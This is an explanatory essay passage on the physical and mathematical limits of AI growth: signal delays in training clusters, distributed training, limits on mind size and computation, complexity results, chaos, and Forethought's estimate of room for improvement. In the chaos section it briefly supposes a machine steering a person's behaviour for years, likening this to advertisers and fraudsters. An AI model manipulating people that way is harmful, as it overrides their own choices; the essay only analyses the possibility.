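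Both thresholds rise with the square of the batch size, because a larger batch means fewer steps and more work to share out in each. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, a larger batch hardly helps. Each step changes the parameters based on an average over the whole batch, and once that average is precise, more text adds almost nothing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical size grows slowly as models improve. When they used a faster rate that DeepSeek had reported, the bandwidth threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they considered this rather optimistic.

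Later evidence favours larger batches. DeepSeek's V3 model trained on up to 63 million tokens at a time, almost 16 times the figure in step 3. If nothing else changed, a batch that size would raise the latency threshold about 250-fold. The method of adjusting the parameters also matters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that a newer method, Muon, reached a lower loss than the standard one, AdamW, even when it trained a 30-billion-parameter model with two and three times the usual batch. Tripling the batch would raise the thresholds ninefold. But Muon may not keep this advantage as batches grow. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that it narrowed at the largest sizes, in a model with only 320 million parameters.

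Interconnects have also improved. The 2024 estimate for the H100 assumed fast links among eight chips, and Nvidia now sells racks with fast links among 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that extending such links to every chip in a cluster would raise the bandwidth threshold 20-fold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Also cutting all delays to a tenth would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even with these racks, most of a large cluster still communicates over the slower network.

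### Training in several places at once

If a cluster can't get enough power in one place, its owner can spread it over several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) works through a 10-gigawatt run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It relies on data parallelism between the sites:

1. Extrapolating from recent research gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, a 100-day run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
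2. Signals in fibre take 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network.
3. After each step, the sites exchange adjustments for 72 trillion parameters. At 6 million gigabits per second, this takes about 220 milliseconds including the delay in the fibre.

The exchange adds less than 5% to the length of the run, even if the chips sit idle during it. The connection would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres. Parts of this are already normal practice. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

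A simulation by the glass and fibre maker Corning seems to contradict this. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, found almost no loss when two sites were less than 10 kilometres apart, but at 1,000 kilometres, training on H100s took about 26 times as long. The main difference is that the simulated sites synchronise layer by layer, so the delay recurs many times in each step, whereas Epoch AI's sites compute for almost five seconds between exchanges. In a smaller version of the simulation, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap between computing and communication by less than 1%, because signals already spent most of their time in transit. Corning also makes hollow fibre, in which light travels about 50% faster, but training over it would still take 17 times as long.

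Sites can communicate even less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the copies don't wait for each other. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four American regions with 236 times less bandwidth than usual.

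Infrequent merging can also harm the model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small training run on three supercomputers that spent only 6% of its time communicating. Its final perplexity, which is the loss expressed as the number of equally likely next tokens, was 34.7, against 28.2 for the same model trained in one place, a difference of 0.21 in the loss. By the formula from Hoffmann's group, ten times the compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.08, so 0.21 looks large, although Chinchilla and this small model are too different for an exact comparison.

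Distance has turned out to be a smaller obstacle to training than it seemed in 2024, mainly because models can learn even when communication is slow. Thinking at high speed may still require fast communication.

### How large a single mind can be

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, considered how large a thinking machine could get in Sandberg (1999), *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. The paper measures how spread out a system is by the ratio

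S = length ÷ (signal speed × time),

where the time is how long one basic step of the system takes. S is therefore the number of steps that go by while a signal crosses the system. For a human brain, with a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres per second and a step of a millisecond, S is 1. The other rows in the table apply the formula to machines.

| System | One step | S |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 |
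| Chip 3 cm wide, with signals at light speed | One cycle at 2 gigahertz | 0.2 |
| Epoch AI's 4,800 km network | One training step of 4.8 seconds | 0.005 |
| The same network | One cycle at 2 gigahertz | 48 million |

The last two rows describe the same machine. It is more unified than a brain as a learning system, but when it has to react within a few cycles, it acts as 23 separate places with little information passing between them.

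Sandberg estimates that a mind running at human speed could be roughly 30,000 kilometres in size before signal delays forced it to slow down. People act as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers that distance in 100 milliseconds. The limit shrinks in proportion to speed. For a mind 10,000 times faster than a person, the speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, it is 3 kilometres, about the size of a large data-centre campus. For a mind a million times faster, it is 30 metres.

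Suppose someone spread that million-fold mind around the Earth anyway. Half the Earth's circumference is about 20,000 kilometres, which takes light

20,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.067 seconds, or 67 milliseconds.

The mind would experience this as a million times longer, or about 19 hours. A reply would take at least another 19 hours. Over ordinary fibre, each trip would take about 28 hours.

A mind running a million times faster than a brain could fit within 30 metres if it used as much energy per signal as a brain does. It would need 20 megawatts, which is the power drawn by about 31 of the 650-kilowatt racks that the industry expects by 2027, and a building of that size could hold them. A mind with a thousand times as many parts would need 20 gigawatts in the same space. Nobody knows how to cool that, so the mind would have to slow down or spread out.

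Wiring also takes up a larger share of a machine as the machine grows, as it does in brains. Sandberg sketches a computer called Zeus, a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors switch in a picosecond, so S is about 40 billion. They form a shell 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables. Only 1% of the connections are long, but these take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. A second design, Uranos, is a swarm of machines around a star. It has far more energy than Zeus and can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second, but a message between distant parts takes 11 minutes on average.

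### One mind or many

Sandberg thinks a very large mind could still be one mind if it had layers, with slower levels directing small, fast parts that handle details. Human brains work somewhat like this. Low-level systems begin many actions hundreds of milliseconds before a person is aware of acting, yet the person feels that they made a single conscious decision. Even people who have lost the main connection between the two halves of the brain usually feel like one person.

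That last example also shows a weakness in the argument, because feeling unified is different from acting as one. If something important happened in Spain, the parts of the million-fold mind in New Zealand wouldn't hear about it for 19 subjective hours, long enough for a person to read a book and change their mind about a great deal. The New Zealand parts could wait for news before every decision, which would keep the mind consistent but make it about as slow as a person. Or they could act on what they knew and settle any conflicts later. Decoupled DiLoCo uses the second approach for training, giving up strict agreement between the copies to keep them all working.

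The mind would behave as one on decisions that can wait a few days of its own time, but on faster ones it would behave like many minds that share the same goals and communicate slowly, much like a company with offices on several continents. It would have an advantage over a company if its parts began as exact copies, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do without asking, at least until their experiences made them too different.

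A mind split into many would not necessarily be less capable. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. If the work can be split into independent tasks, such as testing a million possible drugs in simulation, a delay of 19 subjective hours hardly matters. But parts of the mind on the other side of the world would not help with a long proof in which every step depends on the last, so that work would be best done in one building.

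## Absolute limits on computation and prediction

Better transistors, radiators or training methods would relax most of the limits on today's machines. But physics also sets limits on any computer, whatever it is made of, and mathematics sets others that would hold even with unlimited energy and time.

### How fast matter can compute

To compute, a physical system has to change from one state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly it can do so. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E needs at least

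t = πħ ÷ (2E)

to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit requires a change of this kind, so the system can perform at most 2E ÷ (πħ) operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, restate the main assumption that E counts only energy above the lowest level the system can have. The theorem concerns the energy a system contains, not the energy it uses up, so it is separate from the Landauer limit. Running logic gates in parallel doesn't raise the total rate of operations. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each flips a thousand times more slowly than a single gate with all of it, so the total number of flips per second stays the same.

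In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed that a mass m can process at most mc² ÷ h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is 2πħ. This comes to 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of what the Margolus-Levitin theorem allows for the same mass. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the later theorem is a sounder basis for a limit of about this size.

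Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2) bits.

The energy includes the system's mass, and the bound assumes an isolated system. Bekenstein argued that if an object held more information than this, dropping it into a black hole could lower the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of 5 centimetres, the bound is about 10⁴² bits.

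### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied such bounds to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², it contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most

2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit arithmetic operations per second. Even if each operation counts as 3,000 elementary steps, the chip is more than 30 orders of magnitude slower than the physical limit.

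Lloyd also estimated how much the computer could remember, and considered two other ways of arranging the same kilogram.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ordinary matter, with one bit per atomic nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |

Nobody could build the machine in the top row. To use all its energy for computing, it would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, which it could remove only by radiating them as heat. Its surface is so small that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

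The black hole would be about a trillion times smaller than an atomic nucleus. It would evaporate in around 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether an answer could be read from the radiation it gave off.

Real computers fall short mainly because nearly all their energy is in the form of mass, which does no computing. They also use far more particles than they need. According to Reilly and Lloyd, each logic gate in an electronic computer moves millions of electrons, and a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, that much energy is enough to flip a bit in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. One cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip takes 300 million times as long. Small quantum computers reach the theorem's limit if the energy considered is only that of the interactions that drive their gates.

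The bottom row of the table is a more meaningful ceiling because it doesn't require an explosion, but reading even a hundredth of that memory once at 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

### Searches that double with every item

Some problems would defeat even Lloyd's computer. Suppose a company wants the best set of projects to fund, and the only way to find it is to test every possible set. Each project is either in or out, so n projects make 2ⁿ sets, and every extra project doubles the work. A million times more compute therefore allows only

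log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 more projects.

The table shows how long the search would take on a machine that tests 10¹⁸ sets per second.

| Projects | Possible sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 42 billion years |

In one year, this machine could handle 84 projects. Lloyd's computer, testing one set per operation, could handle 193. A quantum computer can search in roughly the square root of the number of steps, which doubles the number of projects it can handle in the same time, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of projects.

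The compute needed for other problems grows far more slowly with their size. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns by the school method takes n³ multiplications, so a million times more compute allows matrices with 100 times as many rows and columns. A problem is in the class P if some program can always solve it in at most n^k steps, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check that quickly. Solving large Sudoku grids is in NP because a program can quickly check a completed grid, even when finding the solution is hard.

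Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions also has a fast way to find them. Most researchers suspect that the classes differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it.

### What AI proved about hard problems in 2026

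The standard test case is a puzzle called 3SAT. It consists of conditions with three parts each, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all the conditions hold. A fast method for 3SAT would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods have reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, so a million times more compute can handle about 51 more variables instead of 20. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that better methods can't bring the growth factor per variable arbitrarily close to 1.

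On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that disproves it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^(O(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))),

where O stands for a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the growth factor per variable does shrink towards 1, but extremely slowly.

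The new algorithms are useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's version beats the best older methods on general 3SAT only above about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower that threshold to 2^(8.6 billion). But by the same model, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class, but its main version tries every choice unless there are more than 2^(10 billion) variables. Impagliazzo told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*) that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences.

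Researchers had used ETH to show that hundreds of other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues find that most of these results still hold, in a slightly weaker form, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, an older conjecture that the new algorithms don't contradict. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves such puzzles in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, where L is the length of the puzzle. For example, ETH implied that finding a loop that visits each of the n points in a flat network once takes about 2^(√n) steps. The older hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(n^0.49) steps.

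P versus NP itself is still open, but AI has settled a close relative. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains using two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both have an enormous number of terms, more than six billion for 13 rows. The determinant has a well-known shortcut. Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent has none that uses only additions and multiplications and takes n^k steps for some fixed k. It needs at least

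2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c.

With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, that is only about 3 million steps for a grid with 1,000 rows, which contains a million numbers. So the theorem shows that the number of steps needed eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but not that a grid of any practical size is hard. It also does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can manipulate individual bits as well as add and multiply. Still, Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

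A proof that P = NP might change little in practice. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that such a proof wouldn't necessarily come with a shortcut fast enough to use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length n would count as fast by the definition of P, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length ten.

### Why hard problems often have usable answers

Results about NP describe the worst case. They imply that any fast method must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may not matter in practice. In 2006, a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but their program could rule out vast groups of routes at once.

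A problem that is hard in general can also be easier in the cases found in nature. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of molecules is NP-hard even in very simple models of proteins, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most real proteins well. It didn't need to solve the general problem, because natural selection favoured proteins that fold reliably and AlphaFold learned from tens of thousands of known examples.

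An approximate answer is often enough, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less compute than the worst case requires. But approximation also has limits. In 3SAT, each condition fails for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee satisfying a noticeably larger fraction of the conditions, even when all of them can be satisfied at once.

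According to Quanta Magazine, one of the main questions complexity theorists are still working on is how often hard problems are actually hard. A code is worthless if its messages are hard to break only in rare cases, so cryptographers need problems that are hard nearly every time. A more intelligent machine would gain little from more compute on such problems unless it found a new method.

### Questions that no program can always answer

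Some problems have no general solution, however long a computer runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The proof of this result, known as the halting problem, is short:

1. Suppose that someone has written a tester, H, which reads any program and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program, D, that applies H to D's own text and then does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
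3. H is wrong about D whichever answer it gives, so no such tester can exist.

Five years earlier, Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof. For any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that covers ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. The halting problem offers one way to explain this. If the axioms could prove every true statement of the form "this program runs forever", a tester could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and would eventually either see the program halt or find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

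These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but particular cases can still have answers. Someone could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians could not have used a general tester to find out whether it would stop, but the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 shows that it will run forever. Programmers also use tools that try to prove that a particular program stops, and that return "don't know" when they can't.

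A real computer has finite memory, so it is possible in principle to find out whether a program on it will ever stop, but doing so can take too long. A program with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so it could run for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps before it either stops or starts repeating itself.

The halting problem makes it impossible to run AIXI exactly, but it gives people no advantage over machines unless people can do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that they can, because consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no program could simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention his suggestion as a dissent from the widely accepted view that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process.

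### Chaos and the cost of forecasting

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it could calculate the future as easily as the past. But it would need exact knowledge, and every real measurement has some error. In a chaotic system, such errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold in each unit of time, an initial error e reaches the largest acceptable error, M, after

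t = log₁₀(M ÷ e) units.

Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by one unit of time, and a million times more precisely extends it by six. More compute does not extend the forecast once the measurements are the main source of error.

A ball bouncing between round posts shows where the growth comes from. Suppose that the posts have a radius of 2 centimetres, counting the ball's own radius, and that the ball travels 9 centimetres between bounces. If it arrives slightly to one side of where someone predicted, by a distance e, it hits a part of the post that faces a slightly different way. That turns its path by about 2e/r, where r is the radius. By the next post, the error has grown to

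e × (1 + 2 × 9 ÷ 2) = 10e.

Someone who knew the ball's position to within a millimetre would be 10 centimetres out after two bounces. Knowing it to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would delay that error only until the ninth bounce. Quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know both the position and speed of anything exactly, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path much further.

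Weather is chaotic too. Detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the historical average for the place and season. Averages are often predictable even when individual events aren't, so people can know that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on July 14th. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also drift unpredictably.

Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. If small errors spread through it, even a superintelligence could not forecast exactly what a person will think next week, and a simulated copy of a brain would soon diverge from the original. This unpredictability would not make it harder to build an intelligent machine, because chaos can help a brain think only by acting as a source of randomness, and a computer can get randomness from a random number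 generator.

### Acting without a forecast

An agent that can act needs to predict less. People deal with uncertain weather by building roofs and storing food. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, instead of working out where it will be after nine bounces.

In the example with the posts, suppose a player can measure and nudge the ball after every bounce, and wants to keep it within a centimetre of a chosen path. The error grows only tenfold between corrections, so measuring and nudging to within a millimetre is enough. Predicting the ball's position nine bounces ahead to within a centimetre would require knowing its starting position to within a tenth of the width of an atom.

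Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA sent an old spacecraft called ISEE-3 to a comet it was not designed to visit. The craft had little fuel, but small changes to its course grew into large ones as it flew repeatedly past the Moon.

Steering of this kind works only while the agent keeps watching and correcting. It is also much harder against opponents, who can counteract each push or base their decisions on random numbers. A machine would face both problems in controlling a person's behaviour for years, but it might not need precise control, since advertisers and fraudsters influence people without predicting their exact thoughts.

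Limits on prediction are therefore weak evidence about how far machines could surpass people. Human forecasters also cannot reliably predict the weather more than ten days ahead, and a machine that only matched them at this could still be far better at designing engines or proving theorems. The machine's advantage would be small only in tasks where success depends almost entirely on forecasting a chaotic system.

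### Whether a particular feat is possible

Genewein and colleagues list all these limits and conclude that they don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. The limits mostly rule out particular methods, such as testing every combination or forecasting every detail, and other methods may work. Restoring the climate would mean changing long-term averages, which are easier to predict than daily weather. Developing a treatment for ageing wouldn't require predicting the path of every molecule in the body, just as vaccines work without anyone predicting the path of every virus. Whether such a treatment is possible depends on what kinds of damage ageing causes and whether medicine can repair them, which we can't learn from theorems about computation.

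## Estimating the total room for growth

In February 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought estimated how far AI could improve before it reached physical limits. They put the room for growth in effective compute at 24 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth, or 33 with all the energy the Sun gives off. They published this as a rough research note and warned that they had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

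The sum has three parts because AI could speed up its own progress through three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI would improve | What finally stops it | Room (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, training data and the use of test-time compute | The least computation from which a system can learn | 13 |
| Chip design | Operations per joule | The Landauer limit, unless computing becomes reversible | 6 |
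| Chip production | The number of chips and the power to run them | Sunlight | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space |

The gains multiply, so we can sum their orders of magnitude. The software loop alone could add 13 orders of magnitude, the software and chip design loops together could add 19, and all three loops could add 24 or 33.

### The software figure

More than half of the Earth-based total comes from software, in four steps:

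1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would get through that many in about 30 years.
2. Training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. This assumes that GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2.
3. If GPT-6 turned out about as able as a person, the brain would be a more efficient learner by 5 orders of magnitude.
4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 12 orders. That makes 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

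OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so it's possible to check step 2. The company called it its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Epoch AI had calculated that 3.7 million such chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, at 30% of their peak speed. Scaled down to 100,000 chips, that is

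5 × 10²⁸ × (100,000 ÷ 3,700,000) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is about 70 times less than Forethought assumed. The true figure could be even lower, because Epoch AI's calculation implies that these chips run more than twice as fast as they do in 16-bit arithmetic.

The forecast went wrong because it extended a trend that then broke. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT release used to be roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. Instead, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that market competition left too little time for a larger run.

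A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP may still happen. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the power planned for single sites by 2030 would support a run of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 chips. If they were the same kind of chip and ran for 100 days, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

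If step 2 uses 1.4 × 10²⁷, the gap between GPT-6 and the brain shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to about 3. The software range becomes 7 to 15, with a midpoint of 11, and the totals fall from 24 and 33 to 22 and 31.

Developers may have already used some of the missing room. If Astra is as able as the GPT-6 that Forethought had in mind, then better software has cut the compute needed to train such a model about 70-fold. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would do that in just under four years, close to the three and a half years between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra. If Astra is less able than a person, matching a person would take a bigger training run, and the gap would be wider than 3 orders of magnitude. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI. But today's models remain much better than people at some things and worse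 at others, such as learning continually, so the comparison has no single right answer.

The estimate for the brain in step 1 is even less certain. The table takes each of the three earlier estimates of the brain's speed over 30 years, then adds 8 orders of magnitude for step 4, which is the middle of Forethought's range.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Lifetime total | Orders by which the brain beats GPT-6 | Software room |
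|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ | 3.5 to 4.5 | 11.5 to 12.5 |
| NIST | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 8 |
| Dettmers (2015) | 10²¹ | 9 × 10²⁹ | −2.8 | 5 |

In the last row, GPT-6 already learns more efficiently than a person. There are good reasons to doubt that row, but even the other two rows differ from each other by a factor of more than 1,000.

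### Improving on the brain

Step 4 supplies 8 of the original 13 orders of magnitude, and 8 of the 11 that remain after the correction. It rests on judgement. Forethought takes the range of 4 to 12 from work that Davidson had not yet published, and gives these reasons for it:

- The brain has had far too little training for its size.
- People spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality.
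- Brains have to work within the limits of biology, and people can coordinate only through language.
- Evolution searched blindly, and people differ a lot in ability although their brains are built alike, so the average brain is unlikely to be the best possible.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter illustrates the point about training. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counted as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. To reach that total in 30 years, someone awake 16 hours a day would have to take in about 3 million tokens a second. Synapses and parameters are only loosely comparable, but people take in far less than that.

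These reasons make it likely that something could learn more efficiently than a person, but they don't show by how much. Going from the bottom of the range, 4 orders of magnitude, to the top, 12, raises the corrected Earth-based total from 18 to 26. There must be some limit, since even AIXI needs data to learn from, but nobody has calculated it for the tasks people care about.

### Chips and sunlight

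The 6 orders of magnitude for chips are the gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit, assuming ten bit erasures per operation. Ordinary transistors can cover only about 2 of them, and the rest would require a technology nobody has built.

For chip production, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, which makes

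100 × 3,000 = 300,000,

or a little over 5 orders. A later calculation by the physicist Damon Binder allows a check. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder's solar design would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts if it covered all the land on Earth. That is roughly 1,900 times the electricity the world used in 2025, so the 5 orders hold up, but only in a world with no room for farms or forests. Using a tenth of the land would cost one order of magnitude.

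AI is also using up the 100-fold part quite quickly. The IEA projects that the growth of AI data centres between 2025 and 2030 alone will take more than 1.1% of the world's electricity. Their share could then grow only another 9- to 26-fold before reaching 10% to 30%.

The last 9 orders of magnitude would come from capturing all the Sun's light, rather than only the part that reaches the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so this would yield about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. The usual proposal for doing this is a Dyson sphere (named after the physicist Freeman Dyson), a swarm of solar collectors around a star. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the collectors would need a total area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. If each square metre weighed a kilogram, building the swarm would use up most of the mass of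 the planet Mercury.

### Whether the gains can be added

The sum is right only if the gains are independent, and some of them overlap. Suppose that a chip does 16 times as many operations per joule at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit, and that researchers then find a training method that works at 4-bit precision. The chip designers and the software researchers could each claim a factor of 16, but the combined gain is 16, not 256. Some gains may also interfere with each other. An algorithm that needs few operations but fetches its data from all over memory would make poor use of a chip designed for multiplying large matrices.

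Other combinations could be worth more than the sum of their separate gains. If a new algorithm saves more compute in large runs than in small ones, extra hardware makes the software gain bigger. Forethought's method leaves out both effects, and it's hard to say which would be larger.

A single system also could not use all of this compute. With 2024 methods, signal delays would stop training runs from growing past about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, only 4 orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra. Larger batches could raise that limit by a few orders, but hardware gains of 11 or 20 orders would mostly have to be used for more copies and more separate runs. This would apply to even more of the gains if the hardware were spread around the Sun, where a message can take many minutes to arrive.

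### When feedback runs away

A large amount of room doesn't imply that the loops will accelerate. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when they would. The simplest version of their model is

rate of improvement = a × I^p.

Here I is capability, a is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. The table shows what happens when I starts at 1 and a is 0.5 per year.

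| p | Time to become 1,000 times as capable | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 years | Growth keeps slowing in percentage terms |
| 1 | 14 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 3.9 years | Capability becomes infinite after 4 years |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last row means the system would hit some limit within four years. Jafari and colleagues derive such limits from a facility's power supply, the bandwidth of its memory and connections, and the Landauer limit. They also show that money can't grow faster than exponentially in the long run if borrowing is capped and costs money, and chips and power get more expensive as companies order more.

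Their main result about physical limits is that a cap on power rules out a runaway, but the proof assumes that the productivity of each unit of computation rises at most in proportion to capability. If productivity rises faster, a runaway on a fixed power supply remains possible within the model, and this is the case that people who expect a software explosion have in mind. The cap also depends on how much capability a system can gain per erased bit, the same unknown that weakens Perrier's theorem.

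Jafari and colleagues propose measuring p from company records, but its value depends on the unit of measurement. A time horizon that grows tenfold a year has p = 1 when measured in hours and p = 0 when measured in orders of magnitude. This example gives reason to doubt their claim that rescaling the benchmark losses would leave p unchanged.

### How long it would take

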